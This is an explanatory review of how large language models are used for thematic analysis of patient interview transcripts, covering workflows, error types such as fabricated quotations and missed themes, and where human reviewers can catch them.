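# Human review of AI-assisted analysis of patient interviews

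## Patient interviews, themes and the language model's part in finding them

Clinical researchers interview patients to learn what a blood test can't show, such as how a treatment fits into their day, why they stopped taking it, or what frightened them in hospital. They often study the transcripts using thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding and interpreting patterns of meaning across interviews or other texts. The work is slow, and since late 2022 researchers have been giving parts of it to large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. The findings can shape treatments, trials and services, so it matters who checks them and how.

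In an invented example, a patient with heart failure says, "I count out fourteen pills every morning, and by the end I don't want my breakfast. If I've got the bus to catch, I leave out the water pill."

A researcher reading the transcript marks those sentences as a passage worth keeping and attaches codes, which are short labels for what a passage is about. The first sentence might get the code "burden from the number of medications", and the second "skips diuretic when travelling". A diuretic, or water pill, makes people urinate more, which is inconvenient on a bus. Other patients describe similar compromises, and the researcher groups their codes into a theme, a broader pattern of meaning. Here the theme is that patients skip the pills that disrupt their day. The published study then recommends that a pharmacist go through each patient's list before discharge, ask which pills they skip,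 and look for ones to stop or move to the evening.

Suppose the researcher had labelled the second sentence "poor adherence". That label would lead towards a theme about forgetfulness, and the recommendation would become a reminder on the patient's phone. The service would then be addressing the wrong problem, because this patient didn't forget anything.

The first of those codes comes from a real study. *A Multi-Agent Large Language Model Framework for Automated Qualitative Analysis* (Xu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 12 older heart failure patients in Houston, each prescribed between 6 and 20 medications. "Burden from the number of medications" appeared both in the senior investigator's codebook and in the one produced by the team's language-model system, CoTI. A codebook lists a study's codes, with their definitions and rules for applying them. Under the rules for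 this code, coders might include complaints about the number of pills and leave out complaints about price, which had a separate code in the Houston study.

### How people do it

The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke published the best-known recipe in 2006. It has six phases:

1. The researchers get to know the data by reading the transcripts, usually more than once, and noting first impressions.
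2. They work through the transcripts systematically and generate initial codes.
3. They sort the codes into candidate themes.
4. They review those themes for coherence and relevance, and split, merge or drop the ones that don't hold up.
5. They define and name each theme.
6. They write the report, with quotations from participants.

The University of Auckland's *Thematic analysis* page describes the phases as sequential, though *LLM-TA* (Raza, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that analysts keep moving back and forth between them. Some of the work is collective. In *Providing appropriate health and social care for people with dementia*, an interview study with prisoners and staff in England and Wales, the researchers carried out the last three phases together and brought in a senior qualitative researcher.

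Phase 1 is easy to undervalue because it produces so little written output. Someone who has read the whole invented transcript might know that the bus goes to the care home where the patient's wife lives. That detail changes what skipping the water pill means, and it may appear far from the coded passage.

Deductive coding applies codes that the team fixed before reading the passage. A team might start with "cost", "side effects" and "number of pills" because earlier studies found them. A coder using that list would code the fourteen pills but have no code for the bus. Inductive analysis develops codes and themes from the transcripts themselves, so it can include the bus, but its results are less predictable. Many studies do both. *Patients’ Experiences of a Nurse-Guided Physical Activity Program for Type 2 Diabetes* combined codes taken directly from the interviews with codes based on the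 interview guide and the research objectives.

Researchers also disagree about what coding is. Some treat it as a kind of measurement, in which two people who code the same passage ought to agree and a disagreement is a sign that something has gone wrong. Others treat it as interpretation and value a second reader for noticing something different. The diabetes study took the second view. A colleague independently coded four of the sixteen transcripts to provoke discussion, and the team deliberately left the two sets of codes unreconciled. The study used reflexive thematic analysis, which treats the researcher's own perspective as part of the method and does not seek one correct coding. Braun and Clarke (2023), in *Approaches to thematic analysis*, distinguish this from codebook approaches. They also distinguish a theme, which rests on a shared meaning, from a topic summary, such as "what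 patients said about their pills".

### What the model does

Raza and colleagues give one of the more detailed accounts of finding themes with a language model. They used the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini to analyze nine focus groups with 42 parents of children who had a rare heart defect.

The researchers first wrote a prompt, the instructions that go to the model along with the text. It explained inductive analysis, gave background on the heart condition and told the model to act as a researcher. Software then cut each transcript, typically about 11,000 words, into chunks of no more than 1,500 words, because models can lose detail in long inputs. For each chunk, the model returned codes, each with a name, a description and supporting quotations. It produced about one code for every 225 words, or more than 400 for the nine transcripts. The software pooled the codes, split them into batches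 and sent each batch back to the model to generate preliminary themes. Finally, the model combined the preliminary themes into a final set.

The prompt can determine much of the analysis in advance. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *TAMA*, ran the same focus groups through GPT-4o and specified code names of 8 to 15 words, an 80-word description and around 120 words of quotation per code. The Houston team went further and had one model write instructions for another. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, drafted themes from two of the interviews and used them to expand a one-line request into a long set of rules, which GPT-4o mini then followed for all 12. One worked example in those rules linked a high pill count to mental overload and then to missed doses, so pill burden was already in GPT-4o mini's instructions before it identified that theme in the interviews. The idea did come from the data, through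 the first two interviews, but this falls some way short of coding with an open mind.

Different interviews yield overlapping codes, so many workflows add a merging step. Bai and Finkelstein (2026), in *Multimodule Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration Pipeline for Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Analysis*, tested three newer models in February and March 2026 on interviews about home rehabilitation systems. In the version with two rounds of merging, the 17 interviews with lung disease patients shrank like this:

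| | Codes extracted | After first merge | After second merge | Themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 185 | 43 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 314 | 114 | 64 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 395 | 208 | 129 | 15 |
| Human analysts | 169 | – | – | 7 |

In the Gemini run, each code left at the end stood for about twelve of the original ones. A detail that only one patient mentions, such as skipping a pill to catch a bus, is lost unless a code's name still hints at it after both merges. The model can't recover it later, because in Bai and Finkelstein's workflow it drafts themes from the code names and descriptions it wrote earlier, without the transcripts.

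### Ten minutes against five to eight hours

*Position* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest review of this literature so far as clinical transcripts are concerned. It covers 56 studies that applied language models to thematic analysis, with a cutoff of August 2025, and includes an interview with one cardiac surgeon who had done such analysis by hand. Most of the studies (36, or 64%) used inductive analysis, another 22% combined inductive and deductive approaches, and few were purely deductive. Only nine (16%) used healthcare or clinical material, fewer than used social media, education or programming data. Most used OpenAI's GPT models, mainly versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 32 studies by one of the paper's counts and 41 by another. These studies therefore offer little evidence about how current models handle patient interviews.

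The studies also had no common way of judging their results. About 40% relied on people's qualitative assessment, 27% on automatic similarity scores, and most of the rest on a mixture or on a practical task. The surgeon compared evaluating inductive analysis to "shooting in the dark". Yi and colleagues mainly call for a shared standard of evaluation.

Yi and colleagues also write that a model can produce codes and candidate themes in under 10 minutes, against 5 to 8 hours for human analysts. They cite the TAMA paper and Raza and colleagues' paper, but neither contains the 5 to 8 hours. Both give about 30 hours of human work for the nine focus groups, and Raza and colleagues divide that time among three coders. The range may be for a single interview, since Yi and colleagues also estimate that Americans spend 6.1 million hours a year analysing over 900,000 healthcare interviews, or just under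 seven hours each. If so, they are comparing a person's time on one interview with the model's time on nine transcripts, which understates how much faster the model is.

A bigger problem is that the ten minutes cover only phases 2 to 5. They leave out phase 6, the writing, and phase 1, the reading, which Yi and colleagues themselves call the most time-consuming step. Oddly, the paper says that having people review full transcripts severely limits scale, then in the next sentence calls keeping that requirement essential to practical use in clinics.

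The ten minutes cover only the software's running time, while the 30 human hours included the coders' discussions of each other's codes and themes. Preparing the transcripts, writing the prompt and checking the output also take time. If a reviewer spent one minute on each of the 400-odd codes in Raza and colleagues' study, the review alone would take about seven hours.

The analysis does not always take ten minutes. Raza and colleagues' most elaborate variant, in which the model criticised and redid its own themes, took 90 minutes. Bai and Finkelstein's timings for the 17 lung disease interviews, whose transcripts averaged only about 1,000 words, add up to about half an hour for Gemini 3 Pro and nearly an hour for Opus 4.6 if the steps run one after another. This is still much faster than a person, but the time saved in a real study depends mostly on how much reading and checking the researchers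 choose to keep doing.

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

In human-in-the-loop review, a person can inspect and change a model's output before anyone uses it. Papers in this field use the phrase, or similar ones such as "human-AI collaboration", for very different levels of inspection and change. In *CentaurTA*, Wang, Huang and Dragut criticize existing systems built from several cooperating models for concentrating on themes, neglecting the quality of the underlying coding and giving people limited oversight.

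In TAMA, one cardiac expert fills the human role. The expert supplies the background and goals, defines the criteria for judging themes, and reads the revised themes after each round to decide whether to stop or run another. Xu and colleagues describe no step at which the expert goes through the codes or rewrites a theme by hand. The team gave the expert the decision to stop only after trying an automatic rule, in which the model scored its own themes and finished when they passed 4.5 out of 5. The scores stayed at around 4, and the system kept adding marginal themes such as worries about insurance.

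In Houston, four junior investigators reviewed the analysis. Their screen showed the transcript of one interview next to the extracted passages and themes, and they could rerun the analysis, type in feedback or accept the result. They saw the material much more closely than the TAMA expert did, but had less experience. They also had no say in the merging, because the team left the codebook step out of their application. A junior investigator could have objected to "poor adherence" in the pill patient's own interview, but could have done nothing about the system losing the detail about the bus when it combined all 12 interviews.

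Other designs require a person's approval after each stage. *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a workflow for software engineering research in which people read the material first, then vet the codes, the themes and the final structure in turn. In Bai and Finkelstein's "human-AI collaboration", a person also handled the output at every stage, but the job did not include accepting or rejecting codes. One researcher copied the model's codes into text files, numbered them with a short script and submitted them to the next step. Bai and Finkelstein state that this organising did not change the content of the codes, and they compared the themes with the human ones only after the pipeline had finished.

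## What models get wrong in patient interviews

A reviewer who sees only a model's finished themes can catch some kinds of mistake but not others. The table below sorts six errors by what it takes to find them. The invented examples use the heart failure patient who counts out fourteen pills and leaves out the water pill before a bus journey.

| Error | What it might look like | What it takes to find it |
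|---|---|---|
| Fabricated or altered quotation | "My medication regimen is overwhelming", in quotation marks | Searching the transcript for the words |
| Interviewer's speech attributed to the patient | "So it's the number of pills that gets to you?" given as the patient's view | Searching the transcript and checking who was speaking |
| Real quotation that doesn't support its code | "I leave out the water pill", under "forgets doses" | Reading the output if the mismatch is plain, otherwise rereading the lines around the quotation |
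| Missing theme | Nothing about pills and travel | Rereading the transcripts |
| Generic theme | "Challenges with medication" | Reading the output |
| Lost emotional or cultural meaning | "I don't want my breakfast" becomes "reduced appetite" | Rereading the transcript, and sometimes listening to the recording |

A reviewer can reliably spot only the generic theme from the output alone. Finding the first two errors requires the transcript but little reading, since software can do most of the searching. A missing theme takes the most effort to find, because the reviewer has to read the interviews without knowing what to look for, which is much of the work the model was supposed to save.

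### Quotations

A fabricated quotation is text that a model presents as a participant's words but that is not in the transcript. *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses* (Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues, 2026) reports several from an AI analysis of interviews with 17 Ugandan women recovering from surgery for obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury that commonly leaves women leaking urine. A team of American and Ugandan researchers analysed the interviews first. One of them then put the transcripts through Versa twice, once letting the model develop its own codes and once giving it the team's codebook. Versa is a private system at the University of California, San Francisco that runs on GPT-4o.

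In the first analysis, the model illustrated the women's experiences of fistula with eight quotations, but four of them were not the women's actual words. One read, "Emotionally, the respondent faced significant distress and embarrassment due to the fistula." Because it refers to the speaker in the third person, an attentive reader could catch the error without opening the transcript. Of the 11 excerpts in the second analysis, two were paraphrases and one was attributed to the wrong woman, which is hard to notice without checking the transcripts.

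The workflow probably contributed to these errors. The model analysed each transcript in its own chat, then condensed the 17 write-ups into one in a new chat. It had no transcripts to quote from at that last step, so it could easily have presented a sentence from an earlier write-up as a quotation. Pechilis and colleagues don't trace the errors to a particular step, but they describe the condensing as opaque.

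*Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (Parkington, Teferra and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the set-up can matter. The participants were healthcare workers, not patients, who had tried a virtual reality simulation in a stress-reduction trial. The team gave the same prompts to two versions of GPT-4o (as of August 2024), the plain model and one that could also look things up in Braun and Clarke's account of thematic analysis.

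The plain version extracted 417 excerpts from 20 interviews. Eleven of them contained only the interviewer talking, and another eight had small edits, such as missing filler words. The version with the reference material extracted 251 excerpts, and 68 of those (27%) were the model's own summaries. The model's quoting was much worse when it had more information about the method, and Parkington and colleagues don't explain why.

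When a model attributes the interviewer's words to the patient, a reviewer can easily miss the error because a plain text search will find those words in the transcript. The error can also seriously misrepresent the patient. If an interviewer asks "Was that frightening?" and the patient says "A bit", quoting "frightening" as the patient's answer makes the patient sound far more frightened.

Other teams got better results with quotations. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) reports that a simple process produced 273 codes, each with a quotation, and that all the quotations were in the data. The model had shortened one with an ellipsis. The human researchers who first published the study had also shortened that passage, and they had added a comma.

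The wording of the prompt also affects whether models quote verbatim. *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials* used Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, both from early 2025, to analyse cancer patients' views on joining clinical trials. The first prompt asked for "key quotes or phrases" and let paraphrases through. The researchers noticed this in a test run on 20 online comments and changed the prompt to require verbatim quotations. Outright invention seems to be rare in newer models such as ChatGPT-5. *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026) audited that model, and *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) reports the audit's figures as 1.2%, or 12.4% including partial matches and facilitators' speech.

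A quotation can also be genuine and still fail to support the point. One woman in the fistula study said that when she has no soap, she hangs the cloths she uses as padding out to dry unwashed, and she worries that the neighbours will smell them. The model's excerpt began "When new neighbors come, you get worried" and cut the part about the cloths, so a reader can't tell what smells or what it has to do with fistula. A text search that allowed for the ellipsis wouldn't catch this problem, because every word of the excerpt is in the transcript.

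People also choose odd quotations. *Using a Large Language Model to Support Thematic Analysis of Patient Experiences* (Kivity, Barilan and colleagues, 2026) compared one researcher's analysis of 30 interviews about chronic illness with an analysis by the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researcher illustrated "the role of support systems" partly with a quotation from a patient who works up to 60 hours without a proper sleep and thinks the intensity of the job helps prevent a decline. The quotation isn't obviously about support.

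### Missing themes and generic ones

All the patients in the chronic illness study had at least two long-term conditions. The researcher and Claude each found six themes, and five of them matched. Claude missed the theme of sources of strength, which covered religious faith, caring for other people, personality and a proactive attitude. One patient had said, "My strength comes from God." Ten of the 30 patients were the main carer for a relative, so caring for others was relevant to many of them. Claude's themes cover treatment, family, feelings, daily life and the future, so someone reading only those themes would have no reason to suspect a gap.

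Claude produced more subthemes than the researcher, 43 against 33, mostly because it divided the same material into smaller pieces. Only one of Claude's subthemes was missing from the researcher's list, while five of the researcher's were missing from Claude's. Claude's other 42 subthemes covered roughly the same material as the researcher's other 28.

Parkington and colleagues' human analysts identified nine themes, three of which appeared in the output of neither version of GPT-4o. The human coders marked 428 excerpts in the 20 interviews, and both versions of the model missed 190 of them (44%), a larger share than of the themes. Some of these omissions may not be mistakes, since coders differ over what is worth marking. The plain version also marked 88 passages that the humans had not.

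Saturation, the point at which new transcripts stop producing new codes, can also mislead. The plain model reached it after 15 to 20 transcripts, while the human analyst needed all 99 for some subjects. The model finished with 22 detailed codes and the human with 65, so the model may have stopped detecting new material, although Parkington and colleagues count its early saturation as efficiency. A team that used the model's saturation point to decide how many patients to interview could stop far too early.

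The most serious omission in any of these studies was a single sentence from a woman with fistula. The model quoted her recalling that people had told her she would never heal and was meant to die, but it left out her next sentence: "why don't I commit suicide and die?" Anyone deciding whether women need mental health support after fistula surgery would want that sentence more than almost anything else in the transcript. A reviewer could find it by reading one line past the quotation in the transcript, but an automatic check of the quotation would miss it.

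Generic themes are less dangerous and easier to spot. In the fistula study, the model's themes for this part of the analysis were "physical symptoms" and "emotional impact". The human team's included "urinary incontinence while sleeping", "wearing a diaper or padding" and "self-hatred". Pechilis and colleagues object that the model's labels add nothing to the research question. A reviewer can quickly test for this by asking whether somebody could have written the theme before the first interview.

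Human themes can fail that test too. Both analyses in the chronic illness study had a theme called "emotional challenges and coping", and coping strategies were already a topic in the interview guide. Claude's one distinctive theme, future planning, matches the guide's last topic, expectations for the future. Kivity and colleagues highlight the subtheme of living with multiple conditions as Claude's contribution, but it restates the study's entry requirement. Braun and Clarke would probably call most of these topic summaries.

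### Lost feeling and local meaning

Shanwetter Levit and Saban (2025), in *When investigator meets large language models*, compared three analyses of 33 interviews about how cancer patients made decisions, one by an investigator, one by ChatGPT-4o and one by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The investigator's themes were psychological and emotional, including how cancer disrupts a person's sense of identity. The models' themes mostly concerned structure, timing and logistics. Parkington and colleagues found a similar difference. The human analysts emphasised distress and personal circumstances, while GPT-4o's analysis emphasised systems and procedures.

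The models do identify some feelings. From the chronic illness interviews, Claude picked out a patient who had tears in their eyes when a doctor brought up Ozempic, a diabetes drug, because needing it felt like failure. But the patient had described this feeling outright, and models seem to have more trouble with feelings that a speaker only implies.

*Representing Chronic Pain Experiences Through Manual and AI-Driven Vignettes* reports one participant's opinion of two accounts based on their own video blogs, one written by a researcher and the other by ChatGPT. The researcher connected the participant's moods with particular events, including links the participant had never noticed. ChatGPT stuck to emotions the participant had named, such as frustration and fatigue. The participant found ChatGPT's account "dehumanized" but thought its factual style would suit clinicians better.

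Models can also lose local meaning. The Ugandan women talked about "digging", which in Uganda usually means farm work, and about carrying a "jerrycan", a container for water or fuel. Both words survived translation into English, and the human team kept them in quotations. The model kept the general idea of physical activity but dropped the words. This loss matters for practical advice because a woman recovering from surgery needs to know whether she can dig or carry water. Pechilis and colleagues think that explicit instructions about unfamiliar concepts might help.

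*Evaluating ChatGPT in Qualitative Thematic Analysis With Human Researchers* (Sakaguchi, Sakama and Watari, 2025) quantifies the cultural problem, though I would not rely on most of its numbers.

A study of 30 Japanese interviews, in which patients and healthcare workers discussed "sacred moments" in care, reported over 80% agreement between ChatGPT and a human analyst on descriptive themes such as building relationships, but 30% or less on "fate" and "no experience of sacred moments". But the human analyst did not count how many interviews contained each theme, and the published tables give only ChatGPT's counts. ChatGPT found "no experience of sacred moments" in one or two of the 30 interviews, which would be correct if only one or two people said they had no such experience.

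The result for "fate" is firmer. The human analyst identified it as a theme, but ChatGPT analyzed the 30 interviews five times and never found it. However, the human analyst had met the participants, while ChatGPT had only the transcripts. It is also unclear which model Sakaguchi and colleagues used, since they name GPT-4o in their methods and GPT-4 elsewhere.

### What the models did better

The models were faster, though the headline figures overstate the difference. Pechilis and colleagues report that the fistula analysis took 2.5 hours with Versa and 15 hours by hand. The human total was about 74 hours, but 59 of those were spent applying codes to every transcript, which Versa did not do. In the digital mental health study, the human analysis took around 110 hours and the work with both versions of GPT-4o took 40, mostly a researcher's time spent on prompts and organising output. The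 cost fell from about 3,610 to 1,270 Canadian dollars.

The emphasis on structure and logistics can also be useful. A hospital redesigning its cancer clinic may learn more from the order of appointments and the length of waits than from an account of disrupted identity. In the chronic illness study, Claude grouped scattered remarks about the future into one theme, while the researcher had filed them under emotional coping. Claude's grouping might make some patients' worries about money and long-term care easier to act on.

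Some of the extra distinctions that models draw don't improve the analysis. Versa created a code for multiple surgeries, which the human team had deliberately avoided because the women often didn't specify which operation they meant. GPT-4o had a code for ethical considerations that was missing from the human codes for the same questions, but Parkington and colleagues had covered that subject under a separate research question.

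Sakaguchi and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same prompt three times, and its consistency varied by theme. It found "building relationships" in 26, 26 and 28 of the 30 interviews. It found "dialogue" in two, four and then five, so the count for a rarer theme could more than double between runs. It was consistently wrong about "fate", which it missed in all three runs.

### Which findings recur

Studies most often find that models identify the broad subjects of an interview but do less well with personal or implied meaning. They report this for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in interviews about cancer, chronic illness, fistula and workplace stress. *Prompts, Pearls, Imperfections* similarly reports that an earlier version of ChatGPT produced mostly descriptive themes.

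These studies are less independent than they look. Mor Saban co-wrote both the cancer and the chronic illness papers. In the fistula study, the researcher who ran the model also helped with the human analysis and made the first comparison of the two. The two colleagues who reviewed her judgements knew which analysis was which. In the chronic illness study, one researcher did the whole comparison. Researchers who expect a model's analysis to lack depth may well judge it that way.

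The frequency of fabricated quotations varies greatly with the set-up. Half the excerpts in one Versa analysis were fabricated, and Parkington and colleagues got very different results from the same model on the same interviews. Some of the fistula study's trouble also came from Versa itself, which couldn't accept several files at once, so the researcher had to paste in the transcripts one at a time. It would be wrong to quote any of these rates as the error rate of language models in general.

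The wider literature is also inconclusive. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (Kempny, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies published up to May 2025 and found that 93% used OpenAI's GPT models. Agreement between models and human coders ranged from 36% to 99%, and this variation is hard to explain because three-quarters of the studies reported no model settings. All the models in the four main comparisons here date from 2024. Newer models may be better at implied meaning, but these comparisons didn't test them.

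### What happens before the model sees the text

Before a model reads an interview, people or software have transcribed it and often translated it. The fistula interviews took place in Luganda, Runyankore and several other languages, and both the human team and the model worked from English translations. Two of the human coders were based in Uganda and could ask about a strange phrase, while the model had only the English text.

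*WHO guidelines on physical activity, sedentary behaviour, and sleep* used software to transcribe interviews with Mongolian stakeholders and Microsoft's Copilot to translate them. A bilingual author checked the translations against the Mongolian transcripts, and the team tidied some spoken expressions for clarity. This tidying may remove hesitations or odd phrasing that an analyst would have wanted.

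*Between Hope and Skepticism* avoided part of the problem by coding its interviews in Persian and translating only selected quotations and excerpts afterwards. In *Vulnerability and resilience in symbiotic interaction*, a study of older women in rural China, an assistant translated the Mandarin text back into the Hakka dialect so that the first author could compare it with the recordings. A second translator then checked whether the translation had preserved emotional tone and cultural metaphors, including the attribution of suffering to "fate", an idea that ChatGPT missed in Japanese.

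Even a shared dialect may not be enough to translate an interview accurately. The two researchers who translated the Pothwari interviews for *Treatment experiences and preferences of British South Asians living with recurrent depression* note that wording differs between neighbouring areas. They were confident that they spoke the same version, and they checked each other's translations.

A quotation check cannot catch errors that were already in the transcript. If the model copies a mistranslated sentence exactly, a search of the English transcript will pass it, and only someone who knows the original language and has the original will notice the mistake. Speaker labels can also be wrong. In the digital mental health study, speech-recognition software produced the text and research assistants then marked who was speaking. A wrong label attributes the interviewer's words to the participant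 before the model analyzes the transcript, and a search that checks the speaker will still pass the quotation.

### Whether errors vary with who is speaking

A model's mistakes do more harm when they fall mainly on certain groups than when they are random, because random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large study. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) tested for this using interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews by hand. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 apply 19 of the same codes, then checked whether the models' errors varied with the parents' characteristics, such as refugee status, sex, education and income.

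For many of the codes, the models' errors differed between groups of interviewees. In the experts' coding, refugees were more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions for their child, but that difference vanished in ChatGPT's coding. ChatGPT's coding also suggested that parents had lower ambitions for sons, which the experts' coding did not support. The models also overused most codes, some more than others. The experts found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while ChatGPT found them about three times as often.

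Automation alone doesn't explain this bias, because Ashwin and colleagues also trained small, specialised models on the experts' coding, and those showed the same kind of bias in only one of the 19 codes. Some of the team had helped develop that method, so they had a stake in its success. They suspected that the problem would persist as language models improved, but the models they tested, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now very old. The participants were also parents talking about their children's futures, not patients. Part of the error could have come from translation, since the models read machine translations into English, some from Bengali transcripts of Rohingya speech.

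The clinical comparisons can't show whether models make more mistakes with some groups of patients than with others. Pechilis and colleagues suggest that low health literacy and local languages might have affected Versa's performance, but all 17 of their participants were Ugandan women, so they had no comparison group. Sakaguchi and colleagues had no English interviews to compare with the Japanese ones. Even with comparison groups, studies of 17 or 30 participants could detect only very large differences. To find out whether a model misreads patients who speak through an interpreter, a hospital would need experts to code a much larger set of interviews, with enough of those patients to compare with the rest.

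## Where in the analysis people review the model's work

A reviewer can correct a mistake only if the material they are reviewing still shows it. Someone who reads the heart failure patient's words next to the code "poor adherence" can see that the code is wrong, but someone who reads only the theme "patients struggle with adherence" can't. The table follows an analysis from start to finish, and its last column assumes that the reviewer has only the material for that step.

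| Point of review | What a reviewer can still catch | What the reviewer can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | A question that assumes its answer, such as "Why do patients forget their pills?" | Nothing yet |
| Transcript | Misheard words, wrong speaker labels, poor translation | Anything the interviewer didn't ask about |
| Codebook | Vague, overlapping or missing codes | Subjects in transcripts the team hasn't read |
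| Prompt | Instructions that suggest a finding or limit the number of codes | The same subjects |
| Coded passages | Wrong codes, and quotations that don't support them | Passages the model skipped |
| Merged codes | Codes that don't belong together | The patients' wording, if only code names remain |
| Themes | Generic, overlapping or implausible themes | Details that disappeared in the merging |
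| Final report | Altered quotations and exaggerated conclusions | Anything that never reached a theme |

Reviewers can recover most of what the last column lists by going back to the transcripts, but not the answer to a question that nobody asked. The research question therefore deserves more attention than it usually gets in papers about language models.

### Before the full run

Vague definitions confuse people as well as models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, coded texts from 14 political science studies and had 13 models do the same. The three researchers' agreement on one code, discussion of an adversary's domestic politics, was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, their agreement rose to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. Two small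 models from 2024, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the more detailed instructions.

Researchers can't always tell from a prompt's wording how it will fail. Bai and Finkelstein told their three models to find as many codes as possible. Gemini 3 Pro returned about 10 and GPT-5.2-thinking about 20 to 25, whether they read one transcript or all of a study's transcripts. Only Opus 4.6 produced many more codes when it had more to read. A researcher could discover this by testing the prompt on one transcript and then on several together.

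Wang and colleagues designed CentaurTA so that an expert's feedback changes the prompts for both coding and theme building. One correction can then improve the analysis of every later passage, but a mistaken correction can also introduce errors throughout.

### Coded passages

*Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026) describes in detail the errors that remain visible at this stage. Three medical students at the University of Cincinnati developed 49 codes from a one-hour focus group in which four second-year students discussed a piece of teaching software. The team then gave the codebook to GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) and asked whether each code applied to each of the 48 speaking turns, for a total of 2,352 yes-or-no decisions.

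GPT-4o agreed with the human coding 96% of the time, but that figure is high largely because most codes don't apply to most turns, and 2,173 of the decisions were correct "no" answers. GPT-4o applied a code 151 times, and in 57 of those cases (38%) the human coders had not. It also missed 28 (23%) of the 122 places where they had used a code.

Some errors were obvious from the passage alone. GPT-4o didn't apply the code "history taking" to a turn that contained the phrase "history-taking". Others were clear only from the surrounding lines. One student's account of a simulated consultation that ended too early continued into her next turn, but GPT-4o coded only the first part. It also treated suggestions for new features as things students had experienced. In a patient interview, that kind of error could lead it to code "it would help if a nurse rang me" as evidence that nurses were ringing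 patients.

Not every mismatch was a model error. When the human coders reread long passages that GPT-4o had labelled "excitement", they found an excited tone in many of them.

The Cincinnati team also tried having GPT-4o group the codes it had developed, but eventually dropped that step. The model separated codes from their source text, reworded the text or attached new examples that made no sense. At first it also grouped codes because they were close together in the transcript, so the team had to shuffle the list. Errors like these are hard to review afterwards because the reviewer can't tell which passage a code came from.

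### How merging and model choice affected the themes

Bai and Finkelstein used newer models and provide better evidence on merging. They analyzed 48 interviews with patients who had interstitial lung disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or POTS, a disorder that makes the heart race on standing. In three of their five workflows, the model coded each transcript separately, then drafted themes after zero, one or two rounds of merging the codes. In another, it merged all the codes in a single step instead of in batches. In the last, it coded all the transcripts together.

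They compared the results with the themes that human analysts had found in the original studies. Software turned each theme's text into a set of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the model's themes were to the human ones. It first gave every theme in the shorter list its own partner in the longer list, then matched any leftover themes to whichever theme they most resembled. A score of 1 would mean identical meaning. Averaged over the three groups of patients, the scores were:

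| Workflow | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2-thinking | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 0.858 | 0.868 | 0.883 |
| One round of merging | 0.853 | 0.867 | 0.880 |
| Two rounds of merging | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.889 |
| All codes merged at once | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.885 |
| All transcripts coded at once | 0.863 | 0.865 | 0.888 |

The choice of model affected scores more than the choice of workflow. Opus averaged 0.885, GPT-5.2-thinking 0.863 and Gemini 0.856, while the averages for the five workflows all fell between 0.864 and 0.872. Two rounds of merging slightly lowered the scores of Gemini and GPT-5.2-thinking but did not lower Opus's. Opus was also the slowest at merging, taking about 11 minutes for the second round, while the others took two or three.

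These differences are smaller than they look, because the useful part of the scale is narrow. In Bai and Finkelstein's example, a human theme was about monitoring heart rate and oxygen during exercise. Model themes on the same subject scored 0.89 to 0.96, but themes on other subjects, such as learning to use the equipment, still scored 0.75 to 0.80. They also ran each combination only once, so some of the gaps could be chance. Gemini may also have been at a disadvantage, because they used extended thinking with the other two models and Gemini had no similar mode.

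More seriously, the score can stay high when a model loses most of the material. For interstitial lung disease, Gemini's best score (0.866) came from coding all 17 transcripts at once. That run produced only 10 codes and three themes, while the human analysts produced 169 codes and seven themes. The score probably stayed high because a broad theme resembles many narrower ones.

Each merged code listed the numbers of the codes it combined, and a script found that all of these numbers were valid, so a reviewer could trace a theme back to an interview question. The script confirmed only that the earlier codes existed. Bai and Finkelstein did not check whether each code belonged in its group or fitted what the patient said, and they leave that to future work.

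### A clinician at the theme stage

A reviewer who sees only themes has to rely on what they already know. The expert who assessed the themes from Raza and colleagues' focus groups knew a lot about the families. One theme was about finding relief in a diagnosis after a health crisis. The expert objected that this reflected a few children who had had cardiac arrests, while most parents whose child's condition was found by chance felt more anxious. Another theme was that parents wanted simpler information, when they wanted a comprehensive understanding. Both themes sound plausible, and a reviewer without the expert's knowledge of the families could easily have approved them.

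TAMA, the system that Xu and colleagues tested on the same focus groups, puts some of this knowledge into the model's instructions. It uses three agents, each a copy of GPT-4o. The first generates themes, the second criticises them, and the third adds, splits, combines or deletes themes in response. The cardiac expert's criteria required themes to cover the parents' main experiences, be specific enough to act on, avoid overlap and concern the parents rather than the children. The expert gave examples of that last distinction, such as a parent who feels limited by the diagnosis versus one who thinks the child feels limited. Without the expert's definitions, the criticism was too broad and focused on overlap.

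After this process, the share of human themes with a close match among the model's themes rose from 83% to 92%. There were only 12 human themes, so this is an improvement of one match. Xu and colleagues compared the themes before and after the criticism but didn't test the process without the clinician, so the result doesn't show how much the clinician contributed.

TAMA takes little of the clinician's time, since each round leaves only about a dozen themes to read. Its main weakness is that the third agent looks for missing themes among the sub-themes the system has already found. Good criteria at the theme stage won't recover a passage that the coding missed.

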